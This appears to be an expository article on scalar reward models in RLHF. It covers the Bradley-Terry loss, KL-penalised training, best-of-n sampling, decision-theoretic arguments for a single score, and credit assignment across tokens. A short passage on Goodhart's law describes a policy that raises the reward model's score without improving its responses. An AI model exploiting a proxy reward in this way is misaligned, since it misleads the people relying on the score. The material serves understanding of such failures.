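# Reward models that give one score per response: what the score leaves out and how it fails under optimisation

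## How a reward model learns to score responses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgements of the models' responses. People compare responses to the same prompt, and a second model, called the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any response. The language model is then trained to produce responses with high scores. The reward model takes a prompt and a complete response and outputs one number, so researchers also call it a scalar, or sequence-to-one, reward model.

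*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the approach could work at scale on Atari games and simulated robots. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to language models. In 2022 OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, whose training method became standard.

### Why people cannot score everything themselves

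Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. A model that predicts well may still ignore an instruction or invent facts. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, attribute this to a mismatch between the training objective and what users want. A user might want a funny answer, for example, but nobody knows how to define "funny" as a quantity to optimise. Developers can partly address this by paying people to write good responses and training the model to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. But these demonstrations are expensive, and people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

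Reinforcement learning can use such judgements because it needs only a reward for each attempt, not an example of a good answer, but it needs a great many rewards. Ziegler and colleagues ran 2 million training episodes, each consisting of one response to one prompt, and collected between 5,000 and 60,000 human comparisons, depending on the task. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, ran 1 million episodes and used 64,832 comparisons. Having a person judge every episode would have made labelling cost many times more, and training would have had to wait for each judgement.

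The gap was narrower for InstructGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts, and each training run lasted 256,000 episodes. Since each ranking covered between four and nine responses, the labellers read roughly as many responses as one run generated. But OpenAI trained policies of every size against the same reward model, so it reused the same labels across runs.

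### The three stages

RLHF usually starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. Developers first sample several responses to each prompt and ask labellers which is better. Stiennon and colleagues showed labellers two summaries at a time, while Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four, which spreads the effort of reading the prompt over more responses. Ziegler's team had tried absolute scores in early experiments, but people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained numbers, and in tests on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

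The second stage fits the reward model to the comparisons, so that the response the labeller chose tends to get the higher score. In the third stage, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards the kinds of response that scored well. From here on, "the policy" means the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The "reference policy" is the copy that developers set aside before reinforcement learning begins.

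Developers can repeat the last two stages with comparisons of the new policy's output. Otherwise, a reward model trained only on the old policy's responses has to extrapolate when the policy changes. Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting labels during training and refitted the reward model 19 times. On summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one trained against a reward model fitted only to the original model's output. On simpler tasks, such as continuing a text in a cheerful style, collecting labels during training made no real difference.

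Some current recipes collect no new labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model after pretraining, trains the policy against an existing open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The people whose choices shaped that reward model never saw any of this policy's responses.

### From text to a number

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and each layer updates that list using information from earlier tokens. In an ordinary language model, a final "unembedding" layer converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes the usual modification, which is to replace the unembedding layer with a linear layer that has a single output and read the score at the last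 token.

Scoring a response then goes like this:

1. The prompt and the response go into the network as one sequence.
2. The code picks out the hidden state at the last real token, typically an end-of-sequence marker, and skips any padding that fills out the batch.
3. The linear layer multiplies each entry of that hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the products.

In symbols, with $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response, $h(x,y)$ for the last hidden state and $w$ for the weights,

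$$r(x,y) = w^\top h(x,y).$$

The reward model computes its score from the hidden state at the last token because, in a model that processes text from left to right, only the final position can draw on the entire response. A linear layer reduces this hidden state to a single number. Some implementations add a constant, which makes no difference to what follows. Liu and colleagues list the size of the hidden state for several models, including 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3.

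The weights of the new linear layer start out random, so the scores are meaningless at first. Training then adjusts this layer and the network beneath it together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that the reward models in use range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters and that larger ones generally generalise better. But larger models can be less practical to train, and OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for InstructGPT because training at 175 billion could be unstable. A reward model of any size computes the score in a single pass through the network, without writing out any reasoning.

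### The Bradley-Terry loss

The labels are choices and the output is a number, so fitting one to the other takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the one that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength $p$ and sets the chance that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

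An item of strength 4 therefore beats an item of strength 1 four times in five. Strengths must be positive, whereas a linear layer can output any number, so the next step is to write each strength as an exponential, $p = e^{r}$. For a chosen and a rejected response, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_{\text{chosen}}}$ gives

$$P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}} = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}),$$

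where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Lambert, in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, goes through the algebra line by line. Good parameters are those that make the recorded choices probable, and maximising that probability over the whole dataset is the same as minimising the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

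Statisticians will recognise this as logistic regression on score differences.

Suppose a reward model gives the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.6. The difference is 1.4, and the sigmoid of 1.4 is about 0.80, so the model implies an 80% chance that a judge would prefer the chosen response. The loss is $-\log 0.80$, or about 0.22. If the judge had picked the other response, the loss would have been about 1.62. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, because the difference is still 1.4.

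The slope of the loss determines how much each comparison changes the scores. It is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gives to the judge's choice. This quantity is about 0.20 in the example, 0.5 when the scores are equal, and close to 1 when the model ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost no influence.

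Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. They also changed the formula to assume a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one option is clearly better, and the plain formula treats such mistakes as nearly impossible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls this model of preferences deliberately minimal and notes that it does not claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic.

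A ranking of four responses gives six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. When OpenAI's researchers shuffled all these comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass because each response appeared in many of them. Keeping all the comparisons from one prompt in the same batch fixed this. It also saved computation, because the model had to process each response only once.

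The model can learn only differences between scores from comparisons, so the scores have no fixed zero. Labellers only compare responses to the same prompt, so one could add a different constant to the scores for each prompt and fit the data equally well. A score of 3 on one question and 1 on another therefore does not show that the first answer is better, and a positive score does not mean a good response. The reward model in *Rufus-Air* gave high positive scores to both the chosen and the rejected responses in a public set of human comparisons.

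The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, so developers usually set it by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and OpenAI did the same for InstructGPT with the labellers' demonstrations. The unit does have a meaning under the Bradley-Terry model, where a gap of 1 between two scores corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1 that the higher-scoring response is preferred.

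### Training the policy against the score

In the third stage the policy $\pi$ trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the expected score, which is the average score of the policy's responses to many randomly drawn prompts. Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt shifts this average by the same amount for every policy, so it doesn't matter here that the scores have no fixed zero.

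The second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is the average, over responses that the policy writes, of

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

and its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference policy would rarely have written. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price. InstructGPT used 0.02, at which a response that has become 100 times likelier than under the reference policy costs about 0.09 points of score. That is cheap next to the gap of 1.4 in the example above.

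According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores have some support in the data. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep continuations coherent and on topic, because their labellers judged only style. In some runs they varied $\beta$, raising it when the policy had drifted further than intended and lowering it when the policy had drifted less.

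The usual algorithm for this stage is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). In each round, the policy generates a batch of responses, and PPO makes those that scored better than expected more probable and the others less probable. PPO also limits the size of each update to keep one noisy batch from badly degrading the policy.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model than reinforcement learning, and it leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. It draws $n$ responses to the same prompt, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. Because it uses only the order of the scores within one prompt, a shift in the scale cannot affect it. It needs $n$ drafts for every answer, whereas reinforcement learning does its extra computation during training and then needs only one.

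Always keeping the top draft changes the distribution of answers just as training does, and Stiennon and colleagues use a formula for how far it moves:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The KL distance from the original policy is 1.2 nats for best of 8, 3.2 for best of 64 and 5.2 for best of 512. It grows slowly because each doubling of $n$, the number of samples per prompt, adds at most 0.7 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used up to 60,000 samples per prompt to reach about 10 nats.

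### The score as a proxy

Both methods push up the learned score, and the learned score is a proxy: a quantity that one can measure and optimise, standing in for what people actually want. It is a stand-in at two removes. The labellers who judged InstructGPT's responses were mostly not the users who had written the prompts, and had to guess what those users meant. The reward model then had to guess what the labellers would choose, and in OpenAI's tests it matched them on roughly 70 to 72% of comparisons that it had not trained on. (That is less damning than it sounds, as two labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.)

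Gao and colleagues state Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If the law holds for RLHF, a policy trained hard enough to raise the reward model's score will at some point raise the score without improving its responses, and may make them worse.

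## Why the output is one number per response

Early reward models for deep reinforcement learning, such as those Christiano and colleagues trained for Atari games and simulated robots, scored each step of an agent's behaviour rather than a whole response. The model took the agent's observation and action at one step and returned a number for that step.

Nobody labelled single moments, though. People watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. The reward model's score for a clip was the sum of its scores for the steps, and the Bradley-Terry formula compared the sums:

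$$P(\text{clip 1} \succ \text{clip 2}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r(o^1_t, a^1_t) - \sum_t r(o^2_t, a^2_t)\Big),$$

where $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and the action at step $t$. Training had to work out from many such choices which steps deserved the credit.

The clip length was a compromise. On the robotics tasks, the team would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results from single frames. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. Judges took a while to understand the situation in very short clips, so the researchers aimed for the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length.

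Ziegler and colleagues dropped the sum when they moved to language and gave each complete text a single score. The texts were short, at 24 tokens for a continuation and up to 75 for a summary. Stiennon and colleagues kept this design and stated in a footnote that the reward model scores entire summaries, not intermediate steps.

The main text of Ziegler's paper does not discuss the change, but a difference between the two tasks probably explains it. A game lasts far longer than a two-second clip, so Christiano's team needed a reward they could keep adding up after the clip ended. In Ziegler's task, the policy produces one short text per episode and the judge reads all of it, so there is nothing to add up. Christiano and colleagues had also noted that where a single observation gives too little information, the reward could depend on the whole sequence, which a language model reads anyway.

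### How common the design is now

Both designs are still in use. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds up per-step rewards over clips of agents moving around obstacles, much as Christiano's team did in 2017.

For language models, one score for the whole response is still the default, at least in work that outsiders can inspect. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert writes that almost everyone trains on pairwise comparisons reduced to "chosen" and "rejected" for the Bradley-Terry loss. He lists richer kinds of feedback, such as marks on individual passages and written critiques, but says that developers do not often use them extensively. The 2026 recipe Rufus-Air follows the default, training its policy against an open Skywork-Reward-V2 model.

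It is harder to tell what the largest companies do because, as Lambert points out, industrial RLHF is closed. Much of post-training now relies on rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right, and Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer. A scalar reward model may therefore be standard for judging tone or clarity but account for only part of a model's training.

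### People judge whole responses

One argument for giving each response a single score is that it matches how people give feedback. A reader can say which of two summaries is better without saying what each sentence contributed. Christiano's results with clips also suggest that judges need some context to give useful feedback.

How much context evaluators need depends on the task. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that comparisons of single states can be easy to collect, since a judge looks at one frame instead of a video, and can give a richer training signal. *SP3O* (2026) uses segments because comparing long stretches of behaviour could take evaluators too long. It also argues that, under mild assumptions, preferences between segments push the policy in the same direction as preferences between full trajectories. A response of several pages may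 be harder to judge as a whole than a two-line summary.

Judging a whole response also requires weighing its qualities against each other. Ziegler and colleagues observed that a labeller may have a clear view of whether a summary is accurate, grammatical or complete, yet struggle to choose among four summaries that each fall short somewhere. On such four-way choices, the researchers agreed with one another about 61% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. They suggested asking people to describe a summary's problems instead, because two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both are real.

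So the way people judge is a reason to collect labels on whole responses, at least short ones, but a weaker reason to output a single number. Stiennon's labellers were able to give separate marks for coverage, accuracy and coherence, as well as an overall mark, on a seven-point scale. The researchers used those marks to evaluate finished policies, but trained the reward model on plain comparisons.

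### A policy update needs one scale

Reinforcement learning makes some responses more probable and others less, so it needs a way to rank them. Suppose one response scores 3 for accuracy and 1 for clarity, and another scores 1 for accuracy and 3 for clarity. Until someone decides how to weigh accuracy against clarity, these scores don't determine which response training should make more probable.

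This argument is sound, but it applies only at the moment of the update. Developers can keep several scores apart until then and merge them by a rule they have chosen and can inspect. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) does this for agents that search for information before answering. One signal measures the quality of the answer and the other measures progress in finding the right documents, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

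$$\text{answer quality} + 0.25 \times \text{retrieval progress}.$$

With this weight, a perfect answer always beats a worthless one, however well the second agent searched. When two answers are closer in quality, the worse one can score higher. For example, an answer of quality 0.6 with perfect retrieval gets 0.85, while an answer of quality 0.8 with no retrieval progress gets 0.80. Before training on the combined reward, the researchers therefore tried several weights on 3,840 saved attempts and counted how often each weight reversed the order of two answers. The retrieval term also helps when every attempt at a question produces an equally good answer, because answer quality alone would then give the policy nothing to learn from.

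A reward model trained on overall comparisons also learns a trade-off between qualities, based on whatever the labellers happened to favour. Nobody chose that trade-off, and the model has no explicit weight for each quality that someone could look up or change.

Some methods don't use a learned score. SP3O trains the policy directly on comparisons of segments, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) does something similar with pairs of responses. Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment*, an early-2024 post from Lambert's newsletter, objects that DPO pushes every pair all the way into "good" or "bad", whereas a scalar reward has gradations that help reinforcement learning, but it gives no experiment to support this. Although SP3O removes the reward model, its derivation still estimates how much one policy beats another on a single expected return.

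### The optimum depends on one function

The training objective from the previous section, expected score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy, has an exact solution. For a given prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r$ and substituting it into the objective gives

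$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy. The probability $\pi^*$ gives each response is proportional to the reference policy's probability multiplied by the exponential of the score divided by $\beta$.

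For two responses to the same prompt, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, a score difference of 0.1 between two responses multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one by about 150. Two responses with equal scores keep the relative odds they had before training, however else they differ.

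The formula lets researchers estimate how far a training run is from the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for an automatic sentiment score by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them. After 2 million episodes, their policy was still well short of it, and further training closed most of the gap.

The formula is a weak argument for scalar reward models, though. It requires one function $r$ when training begins but doesn't restrict how that function is produced. It could be a weighted sum of five scores, the lowest of the five, or an average over a hundred judges.

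It also depends on more than the ranking that $r$ gives, which is all that best-of-n sampling uses. Stretching the top of the scale changes the optimum even if the ranking stays the same, because the optimum depends on the size of the gaps between scores. A single comparison records only which response won, so the gap sizes come from the Bradley-Terry assumption and from how often judges agree.

### One pass through the network is cheap

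Reinforcement learning needs a score for every response the policy writes, so the compute used per score matters. Interconnects lists simplicity among the attractions of a scalar reward model, which tends to need no prompt engineering and uses about as much compute per score as generating one token. A model that writes out its judgement has to run the network again for every token it writes.

That is a good argument against long written judgements when computing power is limited, but it is not a reason to prefer one number to five. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, each extra output would add only 4,096 weights to the last layer, a negligible increase. Separate scores are expensive because of the labels they need.

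### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The most general argument for a single number comes from decision theory. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's preferences are equivalent to maximising the average of one quantity, which they called utility. Their theorem is about lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with a probability for each. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate its four axioms:

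- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which the agent prefers.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

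An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher average $u$. The function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit.

A policy is a lottery over responses, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem seems to be what RLHF requires. If a judge's preferences satisfy the theorem's axioms, each response can be given a score, and raising the average score is the right goal. Lambert calls this the result that RLHF relies on to justify fitting a scalar reward.

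He then argues that essentially none of the axioms hold for labellers. Their preferences drift during and after the work, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular when the options are complex. Christiano's procedure allowed for failures of completeness by letting judges mark two clips as impossible to compare, and the researchers left those pairs out of the data.

Bowling and colleagues answer a similar objection, drawn from decades of experiments on human irrationality, by separating people's goals from their behaviour, since people may pursue a consistent goal badly. That reply is reasonable for a theory of goals, but it helps little with RLHF, because a reward model learns the goal from the behaviour.

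Even if a judge is perfectly consistent, the theorem guarantees only that a utility function exists, not that the reward model has learned it. Utility gets its scale from choices between gambles, which RLHF labellers never make. Bradley-Terry scores get their scale from how reliably judges prefer one response to another. Suppose every judge picks the version of an answer without a spelling mistake, although none of them cares much. The two versions will then have very different Bradley-Terry scores, even though their utilities are close.

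### One agent and many judges

The theorem is about one agent, while a reward model usually learns from dozens of people. Individual consistency does not carry over to the group. Take three judges and three responses:

| Judge | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three judges each have a transitive ranking of responses A, B and C, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, since A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all these comparisons gives the three responses the same score and predicts that each response in a pair has a 50% chance of being preferred, just as it would if the judges had no preferences.

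Adding up the judges' utilities avoids the circle, but the theorem doesn't fix the unit of each person's utility. If one judge's utilities are 1 for A and 0 for B, and another's are 0 and 1, the totals tie. Doubling the second judge's utilities represents the same preferences but makes B win. The axioms don't determine how to convert one person's units into another's, so someone has to decide.

Lambert also cites Kenneth Arrow's 1950 impossibility theorem, which shows that no voting rule can turn individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a few basic fairness conditions. Developers can still pool different people's judgements, but the pooled score reflects a choice about how to combine them, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's result does not justify that choice.

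### Is a scalar reward enough in principle?

In reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further and proposed that reward maximisation could account for intelligence itself. They wrote that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and they regarded methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases.

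Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argued in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single reward is a special case of a list of rewards, where the list has only one entry. They also argued that maximising a weighted sum of rewards cannot reach every reasonable compromise between them. Suppose one response gets 10 for thoroughness and 0 for brevity, another gets 0 and 10, and a third gets 4 and 4. A reader might want the third. But under any weights that add up to 1, the third scores 4 and one of the others scores at least 5, so the third never ranks first.

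The example counts against weighted sums, but not against single numbers. A rule that scores each response by the lower of its two marks also gives one number, and it picks the third response. Vamplew and colleagues were considering agents that collect rewards over many steps, where such a rule may not split into a separate reward for each step. A reward model that scores the finished response does not have that problem.

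They have a stronger case with strict priorities. A developer might always prefer the safer response, however slight the difference, and consider helpfulness only to break ties. When safety varies continuously, no single score can represent this ordering. The ordering also violates the continuity axiom. The developer prefers a safe and helpful response to a safe but dull one, but adding any chance of an unsafe response, however small, makes the gamble worse than the dull response, so there is no probability at which the two are equally good.

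Bowling and colleagues set out to settle what the reward hypothesis requires. The four axioms give a utility for a complete history of what an agent saw and did. To split that utility into rewards that each depend only on the latest step, they need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. It holds exactly when

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h),$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with an extra step $t$ placed in front, and $\gamma(t)$, between 0 and 1, discounts what follows. In the undiscounted case the extra step must be worth the same whichever history comes after it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) comes to a similar conclusion, that a plain sum of rewards needs an additivity axiom on top of the usual four.

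Text can easily violate the fifth axiom. For example, an opening safety warning improves instructions a lot if they contain no other warning, but hardly at all if they already have one. Christiano's summed rewards depend on this axiom. The move to language removed that dependence, because a single score for the whole response does not require the axiom.

The other four remain, and some sensible goals violate them. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful policy that gives harmful answers no more than 2% of the time. Policy A is harmful 2% of the time and has a helpfulness of 5. Policy B is harmful 3% of the time and has a helpfulness of 10, so the developer must choose A. If each policy is mixed half and half with one that refuses everything, both mixtures stay within the limit, at 1% and 1.5%, and the one containing B is twice as helpful. The developer now prefers the mixture containing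 B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints on averages can fall outside the theorem. A fixed penalty for each harmful answer would fit into a single score, but it expresses a different goal, in which enough helpfulness can outweigh any amount of harm.

The dispute is therefore largely about what counts as a goal. If a goal is a fixed way of behaving, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* shows that a scalar reward can always express it, by giving +1 for the desired action and −1 for any other. If a goal is a preference between outcomes, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward can express it only if every pair of outcomes can be compared and every value can be traded off against the others. Bowling's paper accepts that lists of rewards can express more goals than single rewards,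 but adds that the extra goals always break at least one axiom. Anyone who thinks it is rational to want a hard limit on harm has a reason to reject the axiom instead of the goal.

### Four places where information drops out

Even where one number would be enough in principle, RLHF loses information at four points while producing that number.

| Point | What is available | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
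| Comparison label | A judge's opinion of each response | The reasons, the qualities that mattered, the strength of the preference |
| Pooling of judges | Choices made by different people | Who made each choice, and where groups disagree |
| One-number output | A hidden state of thousands of numbers | Separate qualities, and how sure the model is |
| Placement at the end | A response of many tokens | Which part earned the score |

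A plain choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, and labellers often provide more. Lambert notes that the interface for early Claude models recorded preferences on an eight-point scale, but developers usually reduce such grades to chosen and rejected. When Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10, two good labellers often used the scale differently, and scores drifted as the policy's output changed. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* keeps more information by having judges record reasons with each choice and training the model to predict both.

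Pooling the labellers' choices removes the record of who made each one. On the sentiment task in Ziegler's data, two labellers picked the same continuation out of four only 38% of the time. That disagreement probably came partly from carelessness and partly from taste. The reward model receives only the prompt and the response, so it cannot attribute a choice to one person's taste.

The output layer then reduces everything the network has computed about a response to one score. Christiano's team trained several reward models and used their disagreement to decide which clips to show people, but the agent received only the average of their scores. Adding more outputs would not by itself separate a response's qualities. If a model has one output meant for accuracy and another for tone, but is trained only on which response won overall, no label links either output to its intended quality.

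Finally, the reward model gives its score only once, after the last token. Stiennon and colleagues used no discounting, so the final score counts in full towards every token, whether or not that token helped. Scoring partial responses does not solve this, because the score can change sharply as words are added. When Lambert tested an openly available reward model for the Interconnects post, "I love to walk" scored −0.385 and "I love to walk the dog" scored 2.305. He tried only one model and one sentence, but he also reports that developers commonly penalise truncated responses in PPO because their rewards vary so wildly.

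## Which part of the response earned the score

Suppose a policy answers a question in five sentences, one of them false, and the reward model gives the answer a low score. Training should make the false sentence less likely and leave the others alone, but the score doesn't show which sentence lowered it. Researchers call this problem credit assignment, and *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes it as estimating how much each action influenced the outcome.

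### How the score enters training

A policy writes one token at a time, and Chaudhari and colleagues treat this as a series of decisions. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and taking the action appends that token to the text. In PPO, the token at position $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens gets the reward

$$r_t = \mathbb{1}[t = T]\; r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

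where $y_{<t}$ is the text before that token. The first term is the reward model's score, which arrives at the last token and is zero everywhere else. The second is the KL penalty, split up so that every token pays its own share.

In a response of 200 tokens, 199 get only their share of the penalty. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) points out that this penalty offers no information about how to raise the score.

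### Value functions and advantages

PPO deals with the silence before the last token by training a value function, also called a critic. This is a second model that reads an unfinished response and predicts the total reward still to come. The advantage of an action is how much better things went than the value function had predicted. Writing $V_t$ for the prediction after action $t$, the simplest estimate is

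$$A_t = r_t + V_t - V_{t-1}.$$

Until the final score arrives, this is just the change in the prediction (leaving out the KL penalty).

In this example, the third of the five sentences is false, the final score is −1, and each sentence counts as one action for simplicity. The value function predicts 0.4 at the start and 0.5 after two sentences, then drops to −0.8 after the false one.

| Sentence | Prediction before | Prediction after | Change in prediction | Final score minus prediction before | One advantage for all |
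|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.1 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| 3 (false) | 0.5 | −0.8 | −1.3 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| 4 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 5 | −0.9 | (ends) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1.4 |

The change in prediction assigns nearly all the blame, −1.3, to the false sentence. But this works only if the value function can detect the error, and it has no labels of its own to learn from, only the same final scores as the policy. If its prediction had stayed at 0.5 after the false sentence, the last sentence would have been assigned −1.5 instead.

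PPO limits the effect of such mistakes with a setting, $\lambda$, between 0 and 1. At 0, PPO credits each action only with its own change in prediction. At 1, it also credits the action with every later change, so the total is the final score minus the prediction before the action. The two true sentences before the false one then get about as much blame as the false one, while the two after it get little.

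Some methods do without a value function. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several responses to the same prompt and subtracts from each one's score the average score of the others. If a five-sentence response scores −1.0 and the others average 0.4, all five sentences get an advantage of −1.4. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a 2026 overview of the mathematics, notes that such methods are more memory efficient than PPO because they have no value function.

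### The case for treating a response as one action

Training averages over many responses, which reduces the harm from blaming all five sentences alike. Suppose the false claim appears in half the responses to a prompt, and those responses score −1 while the rest score +1, so the average is 0. Training pushes the false claim down every time it appears. It pushes a true sentence that appears in every response down half the time and up half the time, and the pushes roughly cancel. A shared advantage therefore makes learning noisier without steering it in the wrong direction, so training needs more samples.

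In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that this problem is small in RLHF. The reward model scores only finished responses, so they see no reason to model partial ones and treat the whole response as a single action. A pretrained policy also puts most of its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, which leaves less room for noise than in a game where the agent starts out acting at random.

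They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts and on dialogue, using GPT-4 to compare each policy's responses with reference responses. These are the win rates, in per cent:

| Method | What gets its own advantage | Summaries | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Each token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Each token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | Whole response | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
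| RLOO, four samples per prompt | Whole response | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, vanilla policy gradient and REINFORCE. Vanilla policy gradient is PPO with $\lambda$ set to 1 and the limits on update size removed, and REINFORCE replaces its value function with a running average of past rewards. Giving up token-by-token advantages did not worsen the results here. In a separate test, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 towards 0 made PPO rely more on the value function, and the reward fell steadily.

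PPO's poor result on Llama may be partly due to a bad run, since that policy's responses averaged 16.5 tokens against about 60 for RLOO. The researchers used no human judges and did not study overoptimisation. More importantly, none of their methods received a real reward for part of a response. Their results suggest that a value function trained on final scores adds little when responses are short, but they don't show whether it would help to have someone point out a false sentence.

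### Spreading the final score over the tokens

Chan and colleagues try to get more out of the reward model without new labels. A transformer reads a text using attention weights, which set how much each earlier token contributes to what the network computes at the current position. Their method works as follows:

1. The reward model scores the finished response as usual.
2. The code takes the last layer's attention weights at the final position, averages them over the layer's parallel attention heads, and rescales them to add up to 1 over the response.
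3. Each token receives its weight multiplied by the final score.

If the false sentence in the example drew 60% of the attention and the other four drew 10% each, it would get −0.6 and the others −0.1 each. These shares add up to the original score, so with no discounting, every response earns the same total as before and the best policy stays the same.

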